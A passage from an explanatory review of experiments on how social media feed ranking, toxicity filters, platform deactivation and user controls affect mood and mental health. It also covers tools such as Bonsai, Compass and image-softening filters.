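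The surveys can't show whether Twitter use or the emotions came first, because they asked about both over the same half hour, and the previous survey was at least two hours earlier. The largest drop in mood, 0.25 SD, was associated with using Twitter as a distraction from stressful events, and people who do that are probably already in a bad mood. The researchers also dropped their original hypotheses after seeing the data and treat the results as exploratory.

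Participants again differed widely from the average. Many felt better when they had used Twitter, and personality, age and gender didn't explain who felt better. The study also didn't record which posts people saw or whether the software had chosen them, so its results can't show whether ranking caused any of the changes.

### How far the Twitter results reach

Participants in the audit by Milli and colleagues were younger than Twitter's regular users and more likely to be Democrats. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of regular users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Since Epstein and colleagues found a worse mismatch for Democrats, the audit may overstate the effect for Twitter users as a whole.

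Participants also rated every tweet, while in real use they could have scrolled past some. In the other audit of early 2023, people saw an average of 30 tweets per session, so ten tweets is a third of an average session. One striking tweet may affect how someone feels afterward more than the average of all ten, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this. They also can't rule out that people got tired of answering.

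The audit covers a single, unusual period shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter. *Rabble-rousers in the new king's court* compares the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 users in the same month. A small number of accounts took up much more of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, and Musk's own account was prominent in the ranked feed. X has since changed the weights in its ranking formula, so the size of the effect could be quite different today.

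Other platforms may also treat political posts differently. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to move political posts up the feed, and two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they rank political and health posts by modified rules. The largest effects in the Twitter audit were on political tweets, so the effects might be weaker on those platforms.

### Has anyone asked viewers of video feeds?

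Milli and colleagues collected the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for real users and asked those users how each one made them feel. No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. Researchers have mostly used simulated accounts and software that estimates emotions. Dagtas and colleagues conclude that YouTube favors videos that make users joyful, but they didn't ask any viewers how they felt.

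Simulated accounts have also given conflicting results. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) gave accounts an emotional preference, had them choose videos to match it, and found that the recommendations reinforced negative emotions. Dagtas and colleagues and Cakmak and colleagues audited YouTube Shorts with accounts that watched whatever came next, and feeds that started with a political dispute became more joyful. YouTube may offer lighter videos to someone who shows no preference and more angry videos to someone who keeps choosing them.

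In one experiment that asked people about their feelings, students at a large American public university watched political influencers on TikTok. The videos increased their negative emotions but had no apparent effect on their political attitudes. Landgrave, one of the researchers, told Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine (*TikTok doesn't change minds, it changes moods*, 2026) that the team was interested in TikTok because many young people now get their news there. The researchers chose the kind of videos the students watched, so the result is about political videos, not TikTok's ranking.

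Two newer trials could together show whether the kinds of video that hold attention best also feel worst. *Emotions and Social Media Content* is recruiting about 200 Americans aged 18 to 30 and asks them what emotions each short video triggers. The researchers choose creators from the viewing histories of about 390 young Americans, so the videos should resemble what people see in their own feeds. In a companion trial planned for September 2026, *Social Media Viewership Experiment* (Noy and Rao, 2026), 500 people will scroll through TikTok videos for 20 minutes while the researchers measure engagement with each type of video. Both trials use random selections of videos, so another study would still have to ask TikTok users about the videos TikTok picked for them.

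## Does changing the feed improve people's well-being?

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that changing people's feeds improves their well-being, even though Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked tweets that made readers angrier. When researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen users for weeks or months, average well-being mostly stayed the same, and hiding hostile posts made symptoms of anxiety and depression worse. People who stopped using Facebook altogether felt slightly better.

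### Ranked and chronological feeds on X

X lets people choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through YouGov in July 2023, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

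Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching in either direction by comparing people who had to switch with similar people who kept their usual feed.

The two feeds contained quite different posts. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each. News organisations wrote 11% of the posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one, while entertainment accounts wrote 52% of the ranked posts and 42% of the chronological ones.

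Life satisfaction hardly changed. The researchers turned the answers into a measure of low well-being, so a positive number in the table means that people felt worse. The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the switch had no effect. The 95% ranges in the last column are calculated from the published estimates and P-values.

| Switch | People | Change in low well-being | P-value | Likely range |
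|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to ranked | 1,206 | +0.033 SD | 0.34 | −0.04 to +0.10 SD |
| Ranked to chronological | 3,759 | +0.010 SD | 0.63 | −0.03 to +0.05 SD |

The second row is more informative. It suggests that moving everyone on X's default feed to the chronological one would raise their average life satisfaction by at most about 0.03 SD, half the benefit of quitting Facebook in the largest experiment on the subject. The first row covers fewer people and does not rule out modest harm from turning the ranking on.

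About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed most or all of the time, so the effect of actually using it could be slightly larger than these figures. Turning the ranking off may also not undo its earlier effects, because people still follow the accounts they found through it. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too.

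*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published earlier and based on a smaller experiment in late 2023, measured satisfaction with X instead of well-being. A browser extension tracked 243 American users for a week without changing anything, then locked each person into the chronological timeline for one week and the ranked timeline for another, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.23 on the chronological timeline and 3.21 on the ranked one, although people loaded about 700 more tweets during the ranked week. This result doesn't support Mosseri's claim about Instagram that satisfaction drops sharply on a chronological feed.

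Satisfaction was higher, at 3.38, in the first week, before the extension restricted anyone. In that week, 43% of participants had seen tweets from both timelines, so some may later have missed being able to switch between them. But the unrestricted week always came first, so satisfaction may have fallen because people grew tired of the study. The extension also controlled only part of what they saw, since two-thirds of the tweets in the first week came from other parts of the site, such as profiles and communities.

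### Five rankings designed to do better

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because nobody designed it to make people feel good. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five rankings designed by researchers to inform people or reduce hostility between political opponents. Three of them came from a competition judged by academics. The experiment included 9,386 American adults. A browser extension re-ranked the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on their computers, except in a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election and inauguration.

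The researchers measured well-being with five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". They also combined the Neely Center's questions about good and bad experiences into one index. In the table, positive numbers are improvements and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Ranking | What it did | Well-being | Reported experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
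| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.006 SD | −0.025 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | +0.003 SD | −0.016 SD |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | −0.013 SD | −0.010 SD |
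| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradict political stereotypes | +0.013 SD | −0.064 SD* |
| Add News | Added news on subjects the user already saw, from 95 reliable outlets | −0.016 SD | −0.068 SD* |
| All five together | | −0.003 SD | −0.038 SD* |

The overall effect on well-being was almost exactly zero, with a likely range of about −0.04 to +0.03 SD. Most of the rankings were meant to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, which fell by 0.027 SD. Reported experiences got slightly worse.

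Two of the rankings account for most of that decline. The researchers suggest that bad news and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that users may have lost posts they valued from accounts they followed. The last suggestion doesn't explain much on its own, because Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from a list of outside sources, and its users reported hardly any change.

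The experiment also measured something closer to momentary mood, using a question that appeared in the feed once a week. One version asked people whether reading the platform that day made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". No ranking changed the answers significantly, but few people responded, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on mood.

The rankings affected only a small part of most participants' social media use. Participants actively used the three sites on a computer for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. People could qualify with only 30% of their social media use on a computer. The result shows that improving several minutes a day of mostly text-based feeds doesn't noticeably improve well-being. A platform that changed its ranking everywhere, for everyone, might have a larger effect.

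Many people also dropped out. Only 3,739 completed the final survey, although those who left were spread evenly across the groups.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tried removing the posts that seem most likely to upset people. Their browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit used Google software that estimates what share of readers would call a post toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid posts and comments when that estimate was above 0.33, or about a third of readers.

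The researchers ran the experiment twice, from July to November 2024 and from May to September 2025. They randomly assigned 60% of participants to the filter. Half of the rest saw their usual feeds, and the other half had random posts hidden at a similar rate, to test whether people react to losing posts of any kind. After six weeks, 664 of the original 1,394 participants had answered the second survey and used the extension.

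The filter worked almost perfectly. Toxic posts and comments made up 7.75% of what the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. But the filtered group's mental health got worse relative to the others:

- anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale
- depression rose by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale
- the combined measure of symptoms rose by 0.15 SD, with a likely range of 0.05 to 0.25 SD
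- the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition, which was 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points.

Hiding random posts had no such effect. People in that group had slightly fewer symptoms than those whose feeds stayed the same (−0.08 SD), which could be due to chance. Twelve weeks after the start, the filtered group still had more symptoms (0.13 SD), although fewer people answered that survey and the estimate is less certain.

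The direction of the effect is better established than its size. With this many participants, an estimate had to reach about 0.10 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the experiment could have detected it only with an estimate at least about twice as large. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a new, larger sample.

### Why a cleaner feed might make people lonelier

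Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed companionship along with hostility. A rude post from a friend still shows what the friend cares about, and an argument shows that other people are paying attention to the same thing. Of the possible explanations the researchers measured, loneliness changed most, and was 0.34 SD higher in the filtered group after six weeks.

That figure comes from 342 answers, or about 171 people answering twice, because the researchers added the questions after the first round of the experiment had begun. When they included later answers from the first round, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD but was still statistically significant.

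The effect also seemed larger for people whose feeds were more social. Symptoms rose by an estimated 0.17 SD among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD among those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD among those who mainly used Reddit, which people tend to use to follow topics. The effect was 0.11 SD larger with each SD increase in the share of posts from ordinary personal accounts instead of public figures and organisations.

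Symptoms also rose more among Democrats (0.19 SD) and Republicans (0.16 SD) than among independents (0.03 SD). On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured their own side, 11% favoured the other side, and the rest were unclear. The filter therefore often hid posts that supported the user's own views.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned the filter but not the number of friends in someone's feed, and people who see many friends in their feeds may differ in other ways. The researchers also had to estimate the mix of accounts from posts that people received after the experiment started.

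The results from random hiding are harder to reconcile with the explanation. That version of the extension also hid friends' ordinary posts, and symptoms didn't rise. If people suffer from losing signs that others are around, losing those posts should have hurt them too. The explanation can hold only if heated posts give people a much stronger sense of company than ordinary ones do. They may, since arguments attract attention and replies, but the experiment didn't test this. Fear of missing out didn't change either, although losing track of friends' arguments might well cause it.

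The researchers also considered whether seeing other people's rudeness helps users feel good about themselves by comparison. People in the filtered group rated their own qualities less favourably relative to others (−0.19 SD), but the result was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* partly checks the main finding by testing a ranking that moved toxic posts down the feed. Well-being did not measurably change among 1,400 people (likely range −0.05 to +0.06 SD), so the ranking probably didn't cause harm as large as the filter's. But moving a post down is milder than hiding it, because people can still see it if they scroll far enough. The study also measured well-being with five statements about feeling cheerful or rested, and those scores may change differently from scores on a list of symptoms.

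A more direct test would randomly hide friends' toxic posts for some people and strangers' toxic posts for others. If Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues are right, the first group should become lonelier and the second should be largely unaffected. If both groups became lonelier by the same amount, or neither did, that would be evidence against their explanation.

### Quitting Facebook or Instagram

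Deactivation experiments test more than the feed, because people who leave a platform lose everything else on it too. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, was run in partnership with Meta. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on that platform. It offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week. Participants could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp.

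Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Six weeks off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain because its P-value rose from 0.016 to 0.14 when the researchers adjusted for all 61 outcomes in the wider study, most of them political.

An earlier experiment kept people off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found an improvement of 0.09 SD, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. The table compares these results with those of the feed experiments. Positive numbers mean people did better.

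| Change | Length | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from X's ranked feed to the chronological one | 7 weeks | −0.01 SD |
| Moved from X's chronological feed to the ranked one | 7 weeks | −0.03 SD |
| Five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | up to 6 months | 0.00 SD |
| Toxic posts hidden on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 weeks | −0.15 SD |
| Facebook deactivated, 2018 | 4 weeks | +0.09 SD |
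| Facebook deactivated, 2020 | 6 weeks | +0.06 SD |
| Instagram deactivated, 2020 | 6 weeks | +0.04 SD |

The outcomes range from life satisfaction to symptoms of depression, but the benefits of quitting are modest. An average psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 SD, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Six weeks without Facebook improved it by a little over a fifth as much.

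App records show that people spent most of the time they freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they freed by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram result therefore measures the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps, which may have included other recommendation feeds. Someone who gave up Instagram and its replacements might benefit more, or might miss the contact with friends.

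Some of Facebook's harm may have nothing to do with ranking. A study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that it worsened students' mental health, even though Facebook had no news feed then. One suggested reason is that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. If the harm came from friends' profiles and photos, better ranking wouldn't remove it.

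Quitting Facebook also removes its toxic posts, yet people who quit felt better, while people who used a filter to hide toxic posts felt worse. Both results can be true if the rest of Facebook does enough harm to outweigh the company people lose when they leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues favour this explanation and think the harm likely comes from users comparing themselves with one another. The other possibility is that the filter experiment overestimated the effect or that its result was due to chance. The Facebook deactivation experiment is more reliable than the filter experiment because it had about 30 times as many participants and its results fit those of the 2018 deactivation experiment.

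### What people notice and what their symptoms show

People whose feeds were filtered in the experiment didn't seem to notice the change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked participants whether their experience of social media had changed during the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, the filtered group's average answer was 0.03 points lower than everyone else's, which is practically no difference. The extension usually hid posts before they reached the screen and closed the gaps. On Facebook it replaced hidden comments with the words "Deleted comment", but that didn't lead people to report more change.

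The alternative rankings produced the opposite pattern. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, but their well-being stayed the same. People's opinions of a feed and their well-being can evidently change separately.

It is therefore risky to measure only users' experience or only their well-being. A company that asked users only about their experience of the toxicity filter might have launched it without learning that their symptoms had worsened. A company that looked only at well-being might have missed that two of the new rankings annoyed people. For the same reason, users may misjudge why they feel bad. Someone who feels low after a month on an app may blame the videos they remember best, when the cause is something they never noticed, such as hearing less from friends.

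The comparison has limits. The researchers asked about change only after the study was under way, and people may have noticed calmer feeds without considering this a change in their "experience". The symptom scores are also self-reported, covering problems such as poor sleep and worry over two weeks. They are better tested than a question about an app, but they aren't a diagnosis.

### Where the experiments miss the complaints

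These experiments changed whether software ranked the feed, how it ranked political posts, and whether people saw rude posts. None of them changed what users complain about most. In workshops and interviews, people described sharp changes of tone, painful videos at the wrong moment, themes that kept coming back, and controls that didn't seem to work. A toxicity filter would probably not remove a video about a break-up or an eating disorder, because such a video can be polite.

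The University of Bristol briefing on teenagers' feeds describes the same gap in policy, arguing that governments have concentrated on restricting access, removing harmful content and reducing screen time, and have paid too little attention to repeated exposure. Deactivation experiments test the effect of restricting access, and the toxicity filter tests the effect of removing one kind of harmful content. A test of repeated exposure would limit how many videos on one theme a person receives in a week, without banning any particular video.

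The results also depend on when researchers measure well-being. The experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X affected anger and sadness during scrolling but not detectably afterwards. It lasted ten days, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A feed could spoil an evening every week, giving the user a legitimate complaint, and still have little effect on their answer to a question about the past month.

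An average effect of zero can also hide the fact that some people did better and others did worse. In the toxicity experiment, symptoms rose by an estimated 0.05 SD among the quarter of participants who started with the fewest symptoms and by 0.22 SD among the quarter who started with the most. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, such a filter would most hurt the people it is most likely meant for.

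The deactivation study has similar hints. The benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to come from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women aged 18 to 24. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, and comparing many groups will turn up some differences by chance. But the Instagram result fits what young women have said about appearance videos, and it is worth testing in a study designed for it.

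### Image and video feeds

There is the least evidence about the feeds that people complain about most. The toxicity filter and the five alternative rankings relied on text. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* left uncaptioned photos and videos where the platform had put them. The Instagram deactivation experiment took place in autumn 2020, when Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, was less than three months old.

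One study, Mandile's *The Dark Side of Social Media* (2025), links the ranking of an image feed to mental health, but it wasn't a randomised experiment. It used a Dutch survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, before and after Instagram began ranking its feed in 2016, and compared people who had Instagram accounts with people who used only other platforms. Mental health got worse among teenagers on Instagram relative to those on other platforms, apparently because the ranking encouraged unfavourable comparisons with other people. Mandile found that a greater willingness among teenagers to report problems didn't explain the result.

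The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change. Anything else that affected Instagram's teenagers around that time would be counted as an effect of the ranking. For example, Instagram launched Stories, which lets users share posts that disappear after a day, in August 2016. Still, there are plausible reasons why the result differs from the null results on X. Teenagers may be more sensitive than the adults in the X experiment, whose average age was about 50, and photos may invite more comparison than text.

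In their review *Social Media and Mental Health*, Makarin and Mandile (2025) conclude that causal research consistently finds social media harmful to mental health, across platforms, methods and periods. That conclusion mostly concerns whether people use social media at all. Experiments on feed ranking have produced much less consistent results.

The available comparison of TikTok with other platforms comes from a study that estimated each platform's effects separately for each teenager, covered in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health*. Instagram fared slightly better than TikTok and YouTube, and apps for keeping in touch with friends, such as Snapchat and WhatsApp, appeared to do better still. This fits the idea that contact with friends protects well-being, but the comparison is descriptive and can't show what caused the differences.

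None of the experiments described here changed the ranking of a short-video feed. People watch most of these videos in phone apps, which browser extensions can't alter. Like Gauthier and colleagues, researchers could pay people to use an existing app setting, such as TikTok's feed of followed accounts. But Americans spend most of their TikTok time on the For You page, so losing it would be more like quitting TikTok than getting a different ranking.

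To test the complaints, researchers would need to keep the For You page but change one thing about it, such as the number of videos on the same theme or how sharply the tone shifts between videos. They would also need to measure mood several times a day and symptoms every few weeks, to find out whether improvements in daily mood lead to fewer symptoms over several months. TikTok could run such a test on its own users far more easily than outsiders could.

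Recruitment alone would be a serious obstacle for outside researchers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants. Meta found more than 35,000 people for the deactivation experiments in two weeks by placing invitations at the top of their feeds.

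## Do better controls make people feel better?

In the feed experiments, researchers decided what to change and users had little say. An alternative is to give people better control over their feeds. In small trials, new controls have given people more of what they asked for and made them feel more in charge. Hardly any of these trials measured mood, and none tracked well-being over months.

### What people design when they get the chance

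In workshops run by Milton and colleagues, participants designed their ideal platforms by drawing, writing or using craft supplies. The researchers offered no design ideas of their own.

Many designs separated "I like this" from "show me more". One participant added "show more" and "show less" options, since someone can value a post about mental illness without wanting a feed full of such posts. The same participant wanted the software to consider a comment's sentiment, so that an angry reply would no longer count as interest. A "dislike" button was more contentious, because one participant thought it would harm creators' mental health.

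Others wanted sliders they could move when they felt a mood swing starting. One would set how much their engagement affected the feed, and another how far recommendations could stray from their usual interests. At the extreme, engagement would be "incognito" and leave no trace. Someone could then watch a video about a symptom without worrying that more would follow.

Participants repeatedly asked for several feeds instead of one, calling them "containers" or "multiple FY pages", after TikTok's For You page. One wanted a feed just for mental health, with memes, personal stories and resources. Participants also wanted to move posts between feeds and switch each feed on or off. This would address the complaint about heavy videos at the wrong moment, because people could keep those videos in a separate feed and see them only when it was switched on.

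Participants wanted posts to have tags, as on the blogging site Tumblr and the fan fiction archive AO3, so they could block themes. Most thought users should write the tags, because labels from the platform might leave communities feeling "boxed-in". But people describe the same theme in many ways, which is why the TikTok user who filtered out "bride" and "bridesmaids" still got wedding videos. Participants also wanted to flag posts that upset them personally, even if the posts broke no rule, and one wanted the platform to blur triggering posts automatically.

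Platforms' existing "take a break" messages had angered some participants, but they didn't object to every reminder. Some wanted to choose whether to turn warnings on, what would trigger them, and what they would say.

Nobody has built or tested these designs as a set. Milton and colleagues developed some of them into proposals, including one that would let a person write a rule in plain language, such as to show no more than ten videos on a heavy topic today.

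### Do the existing buttons work?

Almost every workshop participant said that the buttons for rejecting posts did not work. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested this on YouTube for a 2022 report, *Does This Button Work?* More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations and gave them a button for rejecting videos. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. For a comparison group, the button sent YouTube no signal.

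The controls helped, but not much. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%.

On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found that "not interested" can have a much larger effect. They had an account search for cooking videos, watch 25 of them, and then scroll through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those about cooking. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of that feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

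Copies of a cooking account then reacted in different ways over the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "not interested", which was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personalisation. The copies that pressed the button saw nine or ten cooking videos each, so they pressed it about ten times. They had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the watch time.

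Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each of three topics. In a final stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The researchers counted a "relapse" if these accounts then received significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "not interested" |
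|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In all, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "not interested". Someone who starts cooking again may be glad to see recipes return. But for a person trying to stay away from betting or dieting videos, a lapse may undo their efforts, and having chosen "not interested" earlier prevents this only some of the time.

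The accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. They rejected every video they identified as on the topic, never developed a new interest, and didn't like, comment on or share anything. ChatGPT classified the videos by topic and missed about a fifth of cooking videos in a check against human readers, so the real proportions of on-topic videos were probably somewhat higher.

These differences may explain part of the gap between the two audits. Mozilla studied real people on YouTube, who rejected videos when they felt like it, while the TikTok accounts kept rejecting one topic. Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results contradict users who say the button failed them. A change can be statistically significant but smaller than the user expected.

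### The controls on offer, and who uses them

Platforms have added controls that affect more than a single post. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, and in December 2025 it began letting them view and edit the list of topics it has inferred they like in Reels. TikTok users can filter out keywords, refresh the For You page to start again, and use sliders to adjust how much they see of broad subjects. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, has promised that people will be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot.

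Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, goes furthest by letting anyone build a feed and publish it for other people to use. These feeds are close to the separate feeds that workshop participants drew. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can now choose from tens of thousands of them, some with tens of thousands of users.

Filters on these platforms can still be crude. A Bluesky user told El Malki and colleagues that they had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics, but it "still manages to creep onto my feed". Another user enjoyed someone's academic posts but not their many football posts, and found that blocking football words helped only up to a point.

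The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation feed that is not based on profiling. That version doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so a user who turns off personalisation still sees strangers' videos that software picks. A feed of popular videos could also contain distressing ones, and it can't adjust for a viewer who wants to avoid them.

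The option of a feed without profiling is also of little use if it doesn't last. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let people in the Netherlands keep that choice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the profiled feed.

There is little public data on how many Europeans use these options. The best comparison comes from the United States, where 24% of the active X users in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had already chosen the chronological feed, a simple choice between two tabs. Fewer people use controls that take more effort. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Compass* that only a small fraction of users build a feed on platforms that allow it, and that people rarely use buttons such as "not interested".

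### Describing the feed in words

Language models, the software behind chatbots, let people describe the feed they want in ordinary sentences. Bonsai, a tool El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, turns such a description into a list of sources and rules about what to include or leave out. A language model then scores posts against those rules, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

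Fifteen Bluesky users, most of them academics, tried Bonsai for at least a week and gave interviews before and after. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. One participant asked to avoid "outrage-farming content", and another ruled out sad, rude and controversial posts. Other people checked a sample of the posts and judged that 70% were relevant to the request and 7% should have been excluded.

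Some participants were relieved that their likes and replies no longer trained the feed. One said it was nice to like or repost something without worrying about the consequences. People in the workshops wanted this separation, and the participants' relief suggests that part of the strain of a feed comes from having to watch one's own behaviour.

Writing the instructions could be uncomfortable or difficult. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write that down when the people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out. Others found their tastes hard to put into words, especially their sense of humour.

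Four people put in a lot of effort and thought it was worth it. Five were content with their first feed and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave it up or had more success with a new one.

Popowski and colleagues suspected that many people can't say what they want until somebody asks the right questions. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed. A chatbot then interviewed a randomly chosen half about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the kinds of post they would find useful or unpleasant. The other half wrote a second description using a list of similar prompts. Everyone then compared the feeds from their two descriptions side by side in the same session.

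| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written prompts | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked slightly more of the posts in the interview feed than in their first feed (56% vs. 50%) and disliked slightly fewer (22% vs. 28%). In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

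The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Those who had been interviewed rated even their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because they had thought more carefully about what they wanted. A control that helps people notice what is wrong with a feed could make them less happy with an ordinary one, at least until the feed improves.

### Reminders inside the feed

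People who set up a control often forget about it. Barua and colleagues designed Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, to ask for preferences while people scroll. If someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, for example, Compass may suggest avoiding that kind of video. It also asks the user when it can't tell whether a video matches a preference.

Compass then adjusts YouTube's recommendations for the user. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the person wants, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube recommends more. It can also insert a video directly or remove an unwanted one before it appears. The users Li and colleagues interviewed did some of this by hand, with searches and deliberate clicks.

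Fifteen people took part in a 10-day trial, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version without the reminders or automatic steering, and had to open a separate page to change their preferences and press a button to realign the feed.

- Videos that matched what people had asked to see made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without the extra help.
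- Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times each on average. The whole of the other group made one revision between them.
- Compass users rated their control over the feed at 5.28 on average, compared with 4.19 in the other group, a statistically significant difference.
- They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not significant.

With groups of seven and eight, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 1.5 standard deviations or more, so the result on time well spent is inconclusive. The two groups did not differ in how much unwanted material they saw, perhaps because both versions hid it automatically. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and everyone used a computer, although most people watch short videos on phones.

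One person in the comparison group forgot the tool existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Compass users didn't seem to mind the interruptions, and both groups found their version easy to use. Barua and colleagues didn't measure mood, and people mostly asked for subjects, such as restaurants in New York or the history of the Beatles, rather than saying how they wanted to feel.

### Softening the images

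Other tools make the pictures in a feed less intense without changing which posts appear. Phones already offer a simple version that turns the screen grey. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to redraw pictures so that viewers would find them calmer and more neutral.

In the main test, 182 people browsed a feed of either original, grey or redrawn pictures. After 30 seconds they could switch to a second feed, and the whole session lasted five minutes. The results didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People spent about as long in the first feed whichever pictures it contained, and the altered pictures weren't rated significantly calmer or more pleasant than the originals.

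In a later analysis of the 171 people who switched, those who had seen grey or redrawn pictures switched sooner than those who had seen the originals. But the analysis left out the people who never switched, ten across the altered groups and one in the original group, so it is weak evidence that the edits helped anyone stop.

The edits also made people look older, covered more of their bodies, changed their expressions and, in some cases, their apparent skin tone. A person who posted a photo might be dismayed to learn that their followers had seen an altered version of their face.

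In *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing*, Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt (2026) built a gentler filter that adjusts colour, contrast and sharpness across the whole frame, so it can't single out a person's skin or clothes. It works in real time on Instagram videos on an Android phone. Fifty-four people rated 12 Instagram pictures. At its mildest setting, the filter lowered the average rating for emotional intensity from 4.55 to 4.36. Turning the pictures grey had a similar effect (4.19), but people thought the filtered pictures looked better than the grey ones.

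The filter also made the pictures slightly less pleasant, from 6.34 to 6.18. It dulls everything a little, including posts that would have cheered someone up, and it can't detect when a video is distressing because of what someone says. Rochi and colleagues say the earlier image-editing research reduced time in the feed, but the experiment by Gebhardt and colleagues found no overall reduction. Rochi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their own filter changes how long people scroll.

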